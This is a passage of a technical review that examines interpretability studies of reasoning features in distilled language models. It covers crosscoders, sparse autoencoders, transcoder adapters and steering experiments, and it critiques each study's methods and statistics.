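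In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each paired with its parent. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and an L1 penalty, and used activations from halfway through the two models. Half of the 400 million training tokens came from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics, science and coding problems, and half came from general text.

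They ranked the features by ‖qⱼ‖ / (‖pⱼ‖ + ‖qⱼ‖), where pⱼ is the feature's vector in the parent and qⱼ its vector in the distilled model. Most features had a ratio near 0.5, which means both models use them about equally, and the number of features fell exponentially towards 0 and 1. GPT-4o-mini then described the 100 features at each end. The features most specific to the distilled model included one for self-reflection, active where the model doubts a result and writes "wait", and one for checking a computation.

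The average ratio was highest for the 14B model, which Baek and Tegmark read as a sign that larger distilled models have more features of their own. However, larger activations in the distilled model would also raise the average, even if it had no new features. The 14B model may also have had more to learn, because DeepSeek-AI made it from the general Qwen2.5 model but made the 1.5B and 7B versions from the mathematical Qwen2.5-Math.

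The same problem affects their test of how well the models organise word pairs such as man–woman and king–queen, where size and type of parent again changed together. If the words in each pair differ by the same vector, the four activations form a parallelogram. The 14B distilled model came closer to this than its parent for every type of relation tested, while at 1.5B the parent usually came closer.

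The L1 penalty makes the labels at both ends of the ranking doubtful. In Minder and colleagues' tests, between half and nearly all of the features that an L1 crosscoder marked as new were mislabeled. Baek and Tegmark's results may have the same problem, because some of the 100 features most specific to the parent were also active in reasoning passages. Latent decoupling, which splits one shared concept into two features, would produce this pattern.

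Baek and Tegmark instead think that the parent's feature only responds to the word "wait", while the distilled model's feature represents self-reflection. They point out that strengthening the parent's feature didn't make the parent correct itself more often, that removing features had little effect on the parent, and that it rarely predicts "wait". But these observations are about how the parent uses the feature, and two models can use the same direction differently. The cosine between the two models' "wait" directions would be better evidence, as would Latent Scaling.

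A further weakness of the removal experiment is that its result follows partly from how Baek and Tegmark chose the features. For four kinds of reasoning, they picked typical words, such as "therefore" for deduction and "alternatively" for a new approach. They set frequently active features with a ratio above 0.5 to zero and measured the change in each word's logit, the score from which a model computes the word's probability. The logit fell substantially in the distilled model and hardly changed in the parent. But removing a feature subtracts hⱼqⱼ from the distilled model's activation and hⱼpⱼ from the parent's, so at a ratio of 0.8, the distilled model loses four times as much.

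Their steering experiments added a feature's direction to the activations while the model generated text. Adding one feature's direction made the distilled model reason at length over "What is 5-1?", and adding another's made it solve a number sequence in a few lines. These are single examples, but they show that individual features can influence how long the model reasons, whether or not the features are new.

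Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for features that influence the word "wait" directly. They trained a similar L1 crosscoder on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its parent, Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 15. To measure each feature's contribution exactly, they would have had to remove the 32,768 features one at a time. They used an approximation instead:

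contribution of feature j ≈ hⱼ × (qⱼ · g),

where g is the gradient of the probability of "wait", the direction in which a small change to the activation raises that probability fastest. One pass through the model gives all the contributions at once. They averaged the results over 620 answers, each cut off just before its first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

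The group of features that promoted "wait" and the group that suppressed it both contained many shared features. Features specific to the distilled model were more common in the suppressing group, although Troitskii and colleagues advise taking the labels "with a grain of salt" because of the crosscoder artefacts. The suppressing features also produced more varied behaviour. On a problem about prime numbers, steering with one sent the model back to its first approach, and steering with another made it repeat that it did not know.

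Troitskii and colleagues then steered with four of these features on 100 mathematics problems. All four made the typical answer longer, by 21–45%, even though three suppress "wait". Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the usual 81% with those three and fell to 61% with the fourth, which promotes "wait". Counting occurrences of "wait" would therefore be a poor way to measure how much these features matter to reasoning.

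### Finding reasoning features with ReasonScore

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, which predates *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) searched for features connected with a wider vocabulary. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and selected ten expressions much more frequent in the reasoning: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another".

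To test whether these words matter, the researchers prevented DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from writing them. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning the same number of random words lowered it only to 48.6%. The effect was less clear on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, where banning the reasoning words lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and banning random words lowered it by 3.8.

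They trained an L1 SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the distilled model, using a billion tokens, half from chatbot conversations and half from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It used 86 features per token on average and had an FVU of 0.315. They then gave each feature a ReasonScore:

ReasonScoreᵢ = aᵢ × Hᵢ^0.7 − bᵢ.

Here aᵢ is feature i's share of the total feature strength near the ten expressions, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and bᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ is the normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten expressions. It is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten and 0 if it responds to only one. A feature that responds equally to two of the ten has an entropy of 0.30, so its aᵢ is multiplied by 0.43. A feature active only around "wait" has an entropy of 0, so its score can't be positive, however strong the feature is.

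Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 features with the highest scores and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They tested all 46 by steering on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They took the nine best, together with one that shortened the answers, and tested them on more benchmarks with the majority answer from four attempts. The table gives some of the results:

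| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH-500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 14,700 | 95.4% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11,100 | 93.0% | 3,400 |

The paper's summary reports a 2.2% accuracy gain and 20.5% longer reasoning on MATH-500, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points and lengthened the reasoning by only 5%. Feature 16778 lengthened it by 20.5% but raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Feature 61104 gave the largest gain on AIME while slightly shortening the reasoning on both benchmarks, so longer reasoning does not seem to cause the accuracy gains.

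The gains are also small in absolute terms. The largest on MATH-500 is 11 problems, and Galichin and colleagues chose the features by their results on that benchmark, which favours features that scored well by chance. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 13.4-point gain is four problems. Still, six of the features improved results on all three benchmarks, including a set of science questions that was not used to select them.

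### Looking for the same features before distillation

Galichin and colleagues conclude that these features exist only after reasoning training. They base this on stage-wise diffing, with Llama-3.1-8B as the original model, the distilled model as the new one, and web text and reasoning text as the two datasets. They counted a reasoning feature as present if any feature in the new SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

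| Steps of SAE training | Model at the last step | Text at the last step | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | pretrained | web | 0% |
| S→D | pretrained | reasoning | 4% |
| S→M | distilled | web | 0% |
| S→D→F | distilled | reasoning | 60% |
| S→M→F | distilled | reasoning | 51% |

The zero for the pretrained model on web text is weak evidence, because the distilled model also scores zero there, even though the 46 features came from that model. Web text apparently doesn't activate the features often enough for an SAE to learn them.

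The figures to compare are 4% for S→D and 51% for S→M→F. Both SAEs had one round of training on reasoning text, but the second was also trained on the distilled model's activations. The gap is therefore hard to attribute to the text. Random differences between SAEs are also an unlikely explanation, because they would have to affect one stage far more than the other.

Despite the gap, the pretrained model may still have had similar features. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a cosine cutoff of 0.7 can miss a feature that rotated. Suppose distillation rotated a feature's direction by 42 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.74, and the new SAE learned the rotated direction imperfectly, with a cosine of 0.9 to the true one. If the two deviations are unrelated, the measured cosine is about 0.74 × 0.9 = 0.67, which is below the cutoff, so the feature counts as absent.

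As a control, Galichin and colleagues could draw 200 random features from the distilled model's SAE, excluding those with high ReasonScores, and look for them at the same stages. If only a few were present at S→D, the 4% would reflect a general rotation of the dictionary. If most were present, the absence of reasoning features would be much more significant. They could also compute ReasonScore for the SAE at S→D itself to see whether the pretrained model has its own features for the same vocabulary.

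Galichin and colleagues repeated the search, but not the stage comparison, on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, and again found features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Such features are therefore not unique to one distilled model, but how they arose in the second model is still unknown.

### Transcoder adapters

Hu and colleagues, whose sparse networks reproduce the change in MLP computation between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version, trained them in three steps:

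1. Start from the distilled model and replace the MLP in every layer with the parent's MLP. Attention and embeddings (the vectors for the input tokens) stay as they are in the distilled model.
2. Beside each MLP, add a small sparse network T, called a transcoder adapter. From the MLP's input x it computes feature strengths aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ), and its output is T(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ.
3. Train only the adapters, so that MLP_parent(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_distilled(x).

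The parent's MLP supplies everything distillation left unchanged, so the adapter has to learn only the difference. If the parent's MLP gives (1, 0) for some input and the distilled one gives (1, 0.5), the adapter must output (0, 0.5). The adapters used few features, between 0.1 and 10 per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for sparse networks that imitate a complete MLP.

The training loss compares activations and next-token probabilities with those of the distilled model and includes an L1 penalty for sparsity. A further term, the bridging loss, compares predictions after activations from one model pass through the remaining layers of the other. This makes each adapter perform its own layer's computation. When Hu and colleagues left this term out, the activations still matched well, but predictions became much worse when only some of the layers used adapters.

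Hu and colleagues trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts, about 380 million tokens, from Alibaba's QwQ-32B rather than DeepSeek-R1. They then measured how often each model's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's. The parent's differed at 39.2% of positions. Giving the distilled model the parent's MLPs, without adapters, produced a difference at 28.5% of positions, and adding the adapters lowered this to between 9.2% and 13.6%. Retraining the complete MLPs on the same data gave 8.5%, so the sparse adapters did only slightly worse.

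On benchmarks, the model with adapters wrote answers about as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained by distillation. The version without adapters behaved much like the parent, so the changes in attention and embeddings are not enough for long reasoning.

It doesn't show that the attention changes are unimportant. They are present in every version with adapters, and the adapter features can't explain them. Testing the reverse combination, the parent's attention with the distilled model's MLPs, would show whether the MLP changes are enough without the attention changes.

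To find out what the new computation is for, Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 of the 229,000 adapter features based on the texts that activate them. About 48% concerned general language, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% concerned behaviour typical of reasoning models. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. This fits DeepSeek-AI's training data, which was mostly mathematics and code. But the adapters were also trained on technical transcripts, which may partly explain why so many features are technical.

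Counting features is a poor way to judge their importance, and hesitation is an example. In one case, the model had correctly found that the answer to a competition problem was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced which adapter features contributed to that prediction. Most of the effect came from features that directly promote hesitation words, some of which received input from features active on the prompt's formatting. Neither the number 70 nor any feature for checking an answer contributed significantly.

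They then selected all 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" and all 811 that respond to prompt formatting, which together make up 2.4% of the adapter features. Removing them cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per thousand tokens and the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens.

Adding the features that promote "wait" is a more informative test than removing them, because removing them is bound to make the word rarer. Hu and colleagues added only the hesitation and formatting features to the model without adapters, which hardly ever produced hesitation words. The hesitation features alone led to 1.5 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens and the formatting features alone to 0.2. Both together led to 8.2, more than with the full set of adapters, so the two groups evidently work together. Changing 50,000 random features had less effect than changing these 5,623.

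Without the hesitation features, responses were less than half as long, but accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, the 2025 AIME. Suppressing the same features in the real distilled model also shortened its answers, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy. Hu and colleagues could apply the opposite effect at only half strength in that model, because full strength made the text incoherent.

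### A backtracking direction in the pretrained model

Most of the input to the hesitation features came from the tokens through the parent model's MLPs, and little came from other adapter features. The hesitation features therefore seem to depend on something the pretrained model already computed. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had reported more direct evidence of this in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

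Ward and colleagues had the distilled model answer 300 questions and used GPT-4o to mark sentences where the model backtracks, or abandons one approach for another. They then ran both models on these answers. For each model, they averaged the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before backtracking began and subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the answers. This gave one direction per model, computed from activations that precede the word "wait".

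At layer 10, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues added each direction to each model while it wrote and counted the words "wait" and "hmm":

| Direction from | Added to the pretrained model | Added to the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | no backtracking | backtracking |
| Distilled model | no backtracking | backtracking |

The pretrained model's direction worked about as well in the distilled model as the distilled model's own. It didn't simply promote the word "wait", since applying it directly to the model's output layer had no significant positive effect on the scores for backtracking words. It also had a much larger effect than several alternatives, including directions for other stages of reasoning. Random noise had some effect too, so such experiments need it as a control.

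Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation repurposed an existing representation. Their result also weakens one of Baek and Tegmark's arguments, which took the parent model's failure to correct itself under steering as evidence that it lacks a self-reflection feature. The pretrained Llama model contains a direction that can cause backtracking in the distilled model, but steering the pretrained model with that direction does not make it backtrack.

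Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They studied one pair of models, and their direction is active almost everywhere in the text, including many places where no backtracking follows. It is probably one of several signals. With a cosine of 0.74, only about 55% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, so the change could still be substantial. The pretrained model was also run on text written by the distilled model. It can represent what comes before a change of approach even if it would rarely write such a passage itself.

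The keyword measure of backtracking is also imperfect. The researchers judged that about 83% of the sentences containing the keywords were real examples of backtracking. This matters most at high steering strengths, where the keywords agreed less well with GPT-4o's labels.

### How a feature can be new and already there

Galichin et al. and Ward et al. studied the same two Llama models, and their results could both be right. Suppose both models have a direction u of length 1 at layer 10 that represents "this approach has stalled". In the parent model, u has no connection to hesitation. Distillation changes an MLP between layers 10 and 19 so that, whenever u is active, the MLP adds a perpendicular direction w of length 1.1. In the distilled model, later layers turn w into the word "wait".

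At layer 10, u is the same in both models. Adding it makes the distilled model produce "wait" but has no effect on the parent, because the parent lacks the MLP computation that responds to u.

At layer 19, u and w always occur together in the distilled model, so the sparsest SAE has one feature for their sum. The sum has length √(1 + 1.21), or about 1.49, so its cosine with u is 1 / 1.49 = 0.67. This is below a cutoff of 0.7, so the feature counts as absent from the parent even though it contains all of u.

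A crosscoder with an L1 penalty would probably treat it as shared. The penalty is proportional to 1 + 1.49 = 2.49 for one feature with the vectors u and u + w, and to 2 + 1.1 = 3.1 for a shared feature for u plus an exclusive one for w. The crosscoder is therefore more likely to learn the single feature, which has a ratio of 0.60 and an angle of 48 degrees between its two vectors. A transcoder adapter, however, would need a new feature that reads u and writes w.

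| Measurement | Result in this example | Study that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction at layer 10 | already in the parent | Ward and colleagues |
| SAE feature at layer 19, cutoff 0.7 | new | Galichin and colleagues |
| Relative length in an L1 crosscoder | mostly shared | Baek and Tegmark |
| Change in MLP computation | new | Hu and colleagues |

This example shows only that the results are compatible. To test whether the 46 features from ReasonScore are new, a researcher could run both models on the same reasoning text and try to predict each feature's strength from the pretrained model's activations with a linear function. If the prediction works on new text, the pretrained model already had the information, whatever the feature's cosine with the closest SAE feature in that model. If the prediction fails, the distilled model computes something that the pretrained model did not represent,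 at least not linearly at the layer tested. Such a failure would be stronger evidence for a new feature than a low cosine.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a pretrained model could reason if it were guided on which step to take and when. They compared nine reasoning models with the models they were trained from. Four of the reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, four were Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and QwQ-32B was trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning.

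They first trained very small SAEs on the reasoning models' activations, averaged over each sentence. The final SAEs had 5 to 15 features, each for a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. SAEs this small are far more stable than ordinary ones. When they trained a 15-feature SAE from five different seeds, an average of 93.3% of the features matched at the usual cutoff of 0.7.

For each type of step, they then trained a vector to steer the parent towards the reasoning model's next token. In the combined model, the parent writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside. Where the two would choose different tokens, the SAE identifies the type of step and the matching vector steers the parent. The measure of success is

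gap recovered = (accuracy of combined model − accuracy of parent) / (accuracy of reasoning model − accuracy of parent).

On three sets of mathematics problems, the models trained by reinforcement learning recovered about 76% on average, and the distilled models about 11%. The two smallest distilled models recovered almost nothing, and those with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered about 15–20%. QwQ-32B recovered about 20%.

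Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new mechanisms. Their paper's title therefore describes only models trained with reinforcement learning. The conclusion about distillation agrees with Ward and colleagues' failure to produce backtracking by steering the pretrained Llama model. A distilled model can have a new mechanism that uses a direction already present in the pretrained model, and steering the pretrained model along that direction doesn't add the mechanism.

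However, low recovery shows only that this reconstruction failed. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the failure to the steering vectors, because the SAE categories were of similar quality for both kinds of model. But a handful of vectors can't supply new domain knowledge, which may be a large part of what distillation adds, according to Hu and colleagues' feature counts. The distilled models also imitate another model's wording, so their parents may need more steering to reproduce it. The models compared also differ in developer, training data and, in some cases, parent, so the type of training is not the only difference.

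Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, removed several of these differences by training two models from the same parent on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned by distillation from Qwen3-32B's correct solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. The parent models were Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and later the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

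Separate crosscoders for the distilled model and the reinforcement-learning model can't show which features the two have in common, because each crosscoder learns its own dictionary. Shi and colleagues therefore trained one crosscoder on all three models. A feature has one strength and three vectors, and its attribution to a model is

attribution to model m = ‖vector in m‖ / sum of the lengths of all three vectors.

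A feature that all three models use equally has an attribution of one third to each. If a feature's decoder vectors have lengths of 0.2 in the parent, 1.0 in the distilled model and 0.8 in the third model, the attributions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. This would suggest that both kinds of training strengthened the same feature, which a two-model crosscoder could not show. A three-model crosscoder would also suit a comparison of a pretrained model, its distilled version and an aligned version.

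The distilled models had many features with a high attribution to themselves, while the models trained with reinforcement learning had few. Performance outside mathematics also fell more after distillation. When Shi and colleagues distilled Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, fell from 77.6% to 30.1%. With reinforcement learning, it fell only to 76.1%.

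Shi and colleagues attribute the contrast solely to the type of training, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was 50 times higher for distillation than for reinforcement learning. Larger updates alone could produce more exclusive features and more forgetting. To separate the two causes, researchers could distill models at several learning rates and compare the reinforcement learning model with those whose weights moved about as far. The crosscoders also used an L1 penalty, which probably inflated the number of exclusive features for both types of training, perhaps by different amounts.

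The study also tracked the features during training, with a crosscoder for each of five checkpoints. The 50 features most specific to the distilled model stayed largely the same from one checkpoint to the next. In reinforcement learning, the top 50 changed almost completely until near the end, which Shi and colleagues interpret as continual reorganisation. A simpler explanation is that if hardly any features differ from the parent, small random differences between crosscoders determine which ones reach the top 50, so the list will change even if the model does not.

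Finally, Shi and colleagues looked for features behind the better performance on other subjects. They took questions that the parent model answered wrongly and the reinforcement-learning model answered correctly, and kept the features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on all five test sets. This left 50 features for the smaller Qwen model and 16 for the larger. Setting these features to zero made the reinforcement-learning models fail on 14–46% of the questions, and strengthening them in the parent models corrected 12–56% of the answers.

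The parent originally got all of these questions wrong, so any disturbance that changes its answers can only raise its score. On a question with four options, a random answer is right 25% of the time. Several of the gains are below or close to that level, although the highest, 56% on a set of science questions, is well above it. Strengthening the same number of random features would show how much of the improvement comes from the disturbance alone.

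## Testing whether a feature is about reasoning

Many features that researchers connect with reasoning are active around a few words, such as "wait" or "therefore". A feature that is active around "wait" may represent doubt about a step, or only the word itself. This difference matters when a model is aligned, because preference training changes the model's style and could make "wait" rarer without changing how the model solves problems.

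Suppose a feature has strength 4 on every "wait" and zero elsewhere. If the distilled model writes "wait" six times per thousand tokens and the aligned model writes it three times, the feature's average strength on the models' own text falls from 0.024 to 0.012. If the feature has been labeled "self-reflection", this drop could be mistaken for a loss of self-reflection, even if the aligned model checks its work just as often but now begins with "let me verify". Running both models on the same text removes this effect. Any remaining change could still concern only how the model represents the word, so a researcher needs to find out what the feature responds to before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

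### Inserting the words without the reasoning

The most thorough test so far comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They first chose candidates in the usual way, by contrast. They took 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from the Pile, recorded each feature's highest strength in each passage, and computed Cohen's d:

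d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation.

Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest d as candidates, using two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. The main models were Gemma 3 4B and 12B, at three layers each, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at layer 19, which makes 14 configurations across the two datasets. For the distilled model, they used the SAE in which Galichin and colleagues had found their ReasonScore features, but selected candidates differently. Eight more configurations covered Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and two other ways of ranking features.

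They then found the words on which each candidate was strongest and inserted a few of them into web text, usually three words per passage. They tried eight methods, such as putting the words at the start or spreading them out, and kept the largest effect. The totals for the 14 main configurations are:

| Effect of the inserted words | Cohen's d | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
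| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Depending on the configuration, 45–90% of candidates showed at least a small effect. In the distilled Llama model, the share was 77% for mathematics and 59% for general questions. The Gemma 2 models had lower shares, 43–56%, and very few large effects.

Keeping the best of eight results favours large effects, but only slightly. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature that doesn't respond to the words would reach 0.2 in at least one of the eight attempts less than 1% of the time. A more serious problem is that none of the eight methods inserts unrelated words. Inserting any three words disrupts a passage, and a comparison with words on which the feature is normally inactive would show how much of the effect comes from that disruption.

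The cutoff of 0.2 is also low. A feature that is weakly active on every "wait" and strongly active where the model abandons an approach would fail the test, although a label such as "backtracking" would be partly right. The share of the original contrast that the words reproduce is more informative. In the distilled Llama model, real mathematical reasoning gave an average d of 0.68 and the inserted words gave 0.90, so the words alone were more than enough to reproduce the contrast. For general questions the values were 0.78 and 0.52, which leaves about a third of the contrast unexplained.

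### Rewriting the text around a feature

For the candidates that inserted words hardly affected, Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. Gemini read the passages on which a feature was strongest and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote two kinds of test text:

- Text with the pattern but no reasoning. This counted as a counterexample if the feature rose above half its maximum strength on the reasoning passages.
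- Paraphrases that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern. These counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum.

The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active where a model planned its answer. It was also active on directions telling tourists what they "first need to" do to reach a temple, but inactive on versions of the original reasoning that avoided this construction.

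Ma and colleagues tested 248 features from the main configurations this way, and none passed. They were highly confident in this result for 236 of them. Seven of the remaining 12 came from the distilled Llama model, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of model most relevant to this report. Another 117 features from the three additional models failed.

The procedure has no positive control, which makes the pass rate of zero less decisive. Nobody ran the test on a feature known to represent reasoning, so it may be that no feature could pass. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One text classed as containing no reasoning is a plan for packing fragile china, which arguably involves reasoning. One paraphrase replaces a passage of deliberation about recent AI research with a plain description of current trends, and a feature for deliberation should be inactive on that paraphrase.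 The paper's conclusion is suitably narrow. It covers only single features chosen by contrast, and leaves open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features or that one feature represents both a word and some reasoning.

The paper's steering experiment adds little evidence. Ma and colleagues strengthened the top three features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They call these changes minimal in the abstract, but two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. They steered at twice each feature's highest activation on reasoning text, which may simply have garbled the answers.

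### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the word instead of the reasoning. They write an activation in reasoning text as

z = av + bg,

where v is the fixed direction of a cue such as "wait". The vector g stands for everything else about the reasoning, which varies because the same argument can take many forms. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over n directions.

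An L1 penalty of α reduces each of these strengths by α/2, but never below zero, in the same way that it shrinks a crosscoder's decoder norms. The cue lies along one direction, so its strength is reduced only once. The varied part has a typical strength of only b/√n in each of its directions, so the penalty can remove nearly all of it.

Take a = b = 1 and α = 0.4. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. If the varied part spreads over 4 directions, its typical strength in each is 0.5, and about half of its squared length survives. If it spreads over 100 directions, the typical strength is 0.1, mostly below the cutoff of 0.2, and only about 1% survives. In general, the surviving share is at most

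√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = α√n / (2b),

which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

For an SAE that keeps the K strongest features, the limit is much weaker, at K × (2 ln(2n) + 2) / n. With K = 100, up to 55% of the reasoning could survive even if it filled all 3,584 dimensions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

The argument assumes that the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, that these are perpendicular, and that the SAE finds the best possible code. It also assumes that the varied part has no preferred direction, and the conclusion depends on this. If "this approach has failed" had a fixed direction, then by the same argument the SAE would preserve it as well as it preserves "wait". The backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B suggests that such directions may exist.

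Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, prove that if each activation combines a few distinct behaviour directions, a trained SAE recovers those directions. This is nearly the opposite of the previous theorem's result, but the two don't contradict each other because they start from opposite assumptions about activations. Experiments are needed to determine which assumption fits a real model.

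### Experiments on two distilled Qwen models

Two studies of distilled Qwen models report features that represent reasoning behaviour. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They compared Thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers, with NoThinking mode, where they forced the reasoning block to stay empty. They trained a separate SAE with 65,536 features for each mode and compared the 20 most active features.

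In Thinking mode, feature 4416 was by far the strongest, averaging 73–75 on easy, medium and hard problems alike. It was active in passages such as "Wait, let's see", and Cheng and colleagues describe it as a reasoning monitor. The strongest NoThinking feature was active mainly on LaTeX, the code for writing formulas. But the two modes produce different text, so features that respond only to words and symbols would show the same contrast.

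The suppression experiments are more relevant. Cheng and colleagues weakened each of the three most active Thinking features while the model was writing its reasoning:

| Change after suppression | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Metacognitive" markers per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| LaTeX expressions per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Answers still in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
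| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Share of distinct words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting share features, and that the model compensates for a blocked feature by producing more reflection. A simpler explanation is that the disrupted model never finishes its reasoning and so never writes a final answer, which would remove the boxed answers and much of the LaTeX. The features also had the highest total activity, so removing that much activation might disrupt the model whatever the features represent. Comparing them with other features of equal strength would test this, but the study doesn't do so.

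The study doesn't control for word cues either. It measures "metacognition" by counting 16 expressions, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", so a model stuck repeating "wait" would score very high. It also doesn't report accuracy. The results show that the model depends on these features, but not that the features are about reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues looked for behaviours in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B without choosing words in advance. They split the model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems into steps, took one activation from the end of each step, and trained a small SAE with 2,048 features. GPT-5 then labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or other. Features active on reflection steps lay close together in the dictionary, as did those active on backtracking steps.

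They averaged the directions of the reflection features into one vector and removed or strengthened this component at the end of every step. On the 2025 AIME, the unchanged model averaged 90.5 reflection steps. The strongest suppression lowered this to 58.6, and the strongest amplification raised it to 166.9. The same vector also worked outside mathematics. On GPQA, suppression lowered the count from 53.2 to 45.4, and amplification raised it to 62.8.

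These effects are large and orderly, but the experiment used the model's final layer. An activation there affects only the choice of the next token, because no later layer can pass it to other tokens. The vector can therefore act only through the first word of the next step. Making "Wait" more likely there would have much the same effect, since a model that has written "Wait" usually goes on to check something. The labels also did not separate behaviour from vocabulary, because GPT-5's labels matched those from a simple keyword search on more than 85% of steps.

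A second vector, which Zhang and colleagues chose to make the model more confident, reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem in 30. Thirty problems are too few to rule out a real loss of accuracy, but the result gives no sign that the model needed most of those steps.

### Triggering worked solutions with one feature

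Better evidence for reasoning features comes from models that aren't distilled from DeepSeek-R1. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, compared prompts asking for a direct answer with prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. They looked for features whose strength differed at the first generated token, then strengthened one such feature at that token only. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

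| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, feature strengthened | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |

This study controlled for word cues with a prompt that asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything. The feature was less active with this prompt than with a request for a direct answer, while several differently worded requests to think activated it strongly. If the feature merely tracked those words, it should have been most active with the restatement prompt.

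The feature may still represent a decision to write out a solution rather than the reasoning in it. The steered models wrote about four to five times as much, which gave them room to calculate. He et al. call the feature a signal of a reasoning mode, and its strength didn't predict whether an answer was correct.

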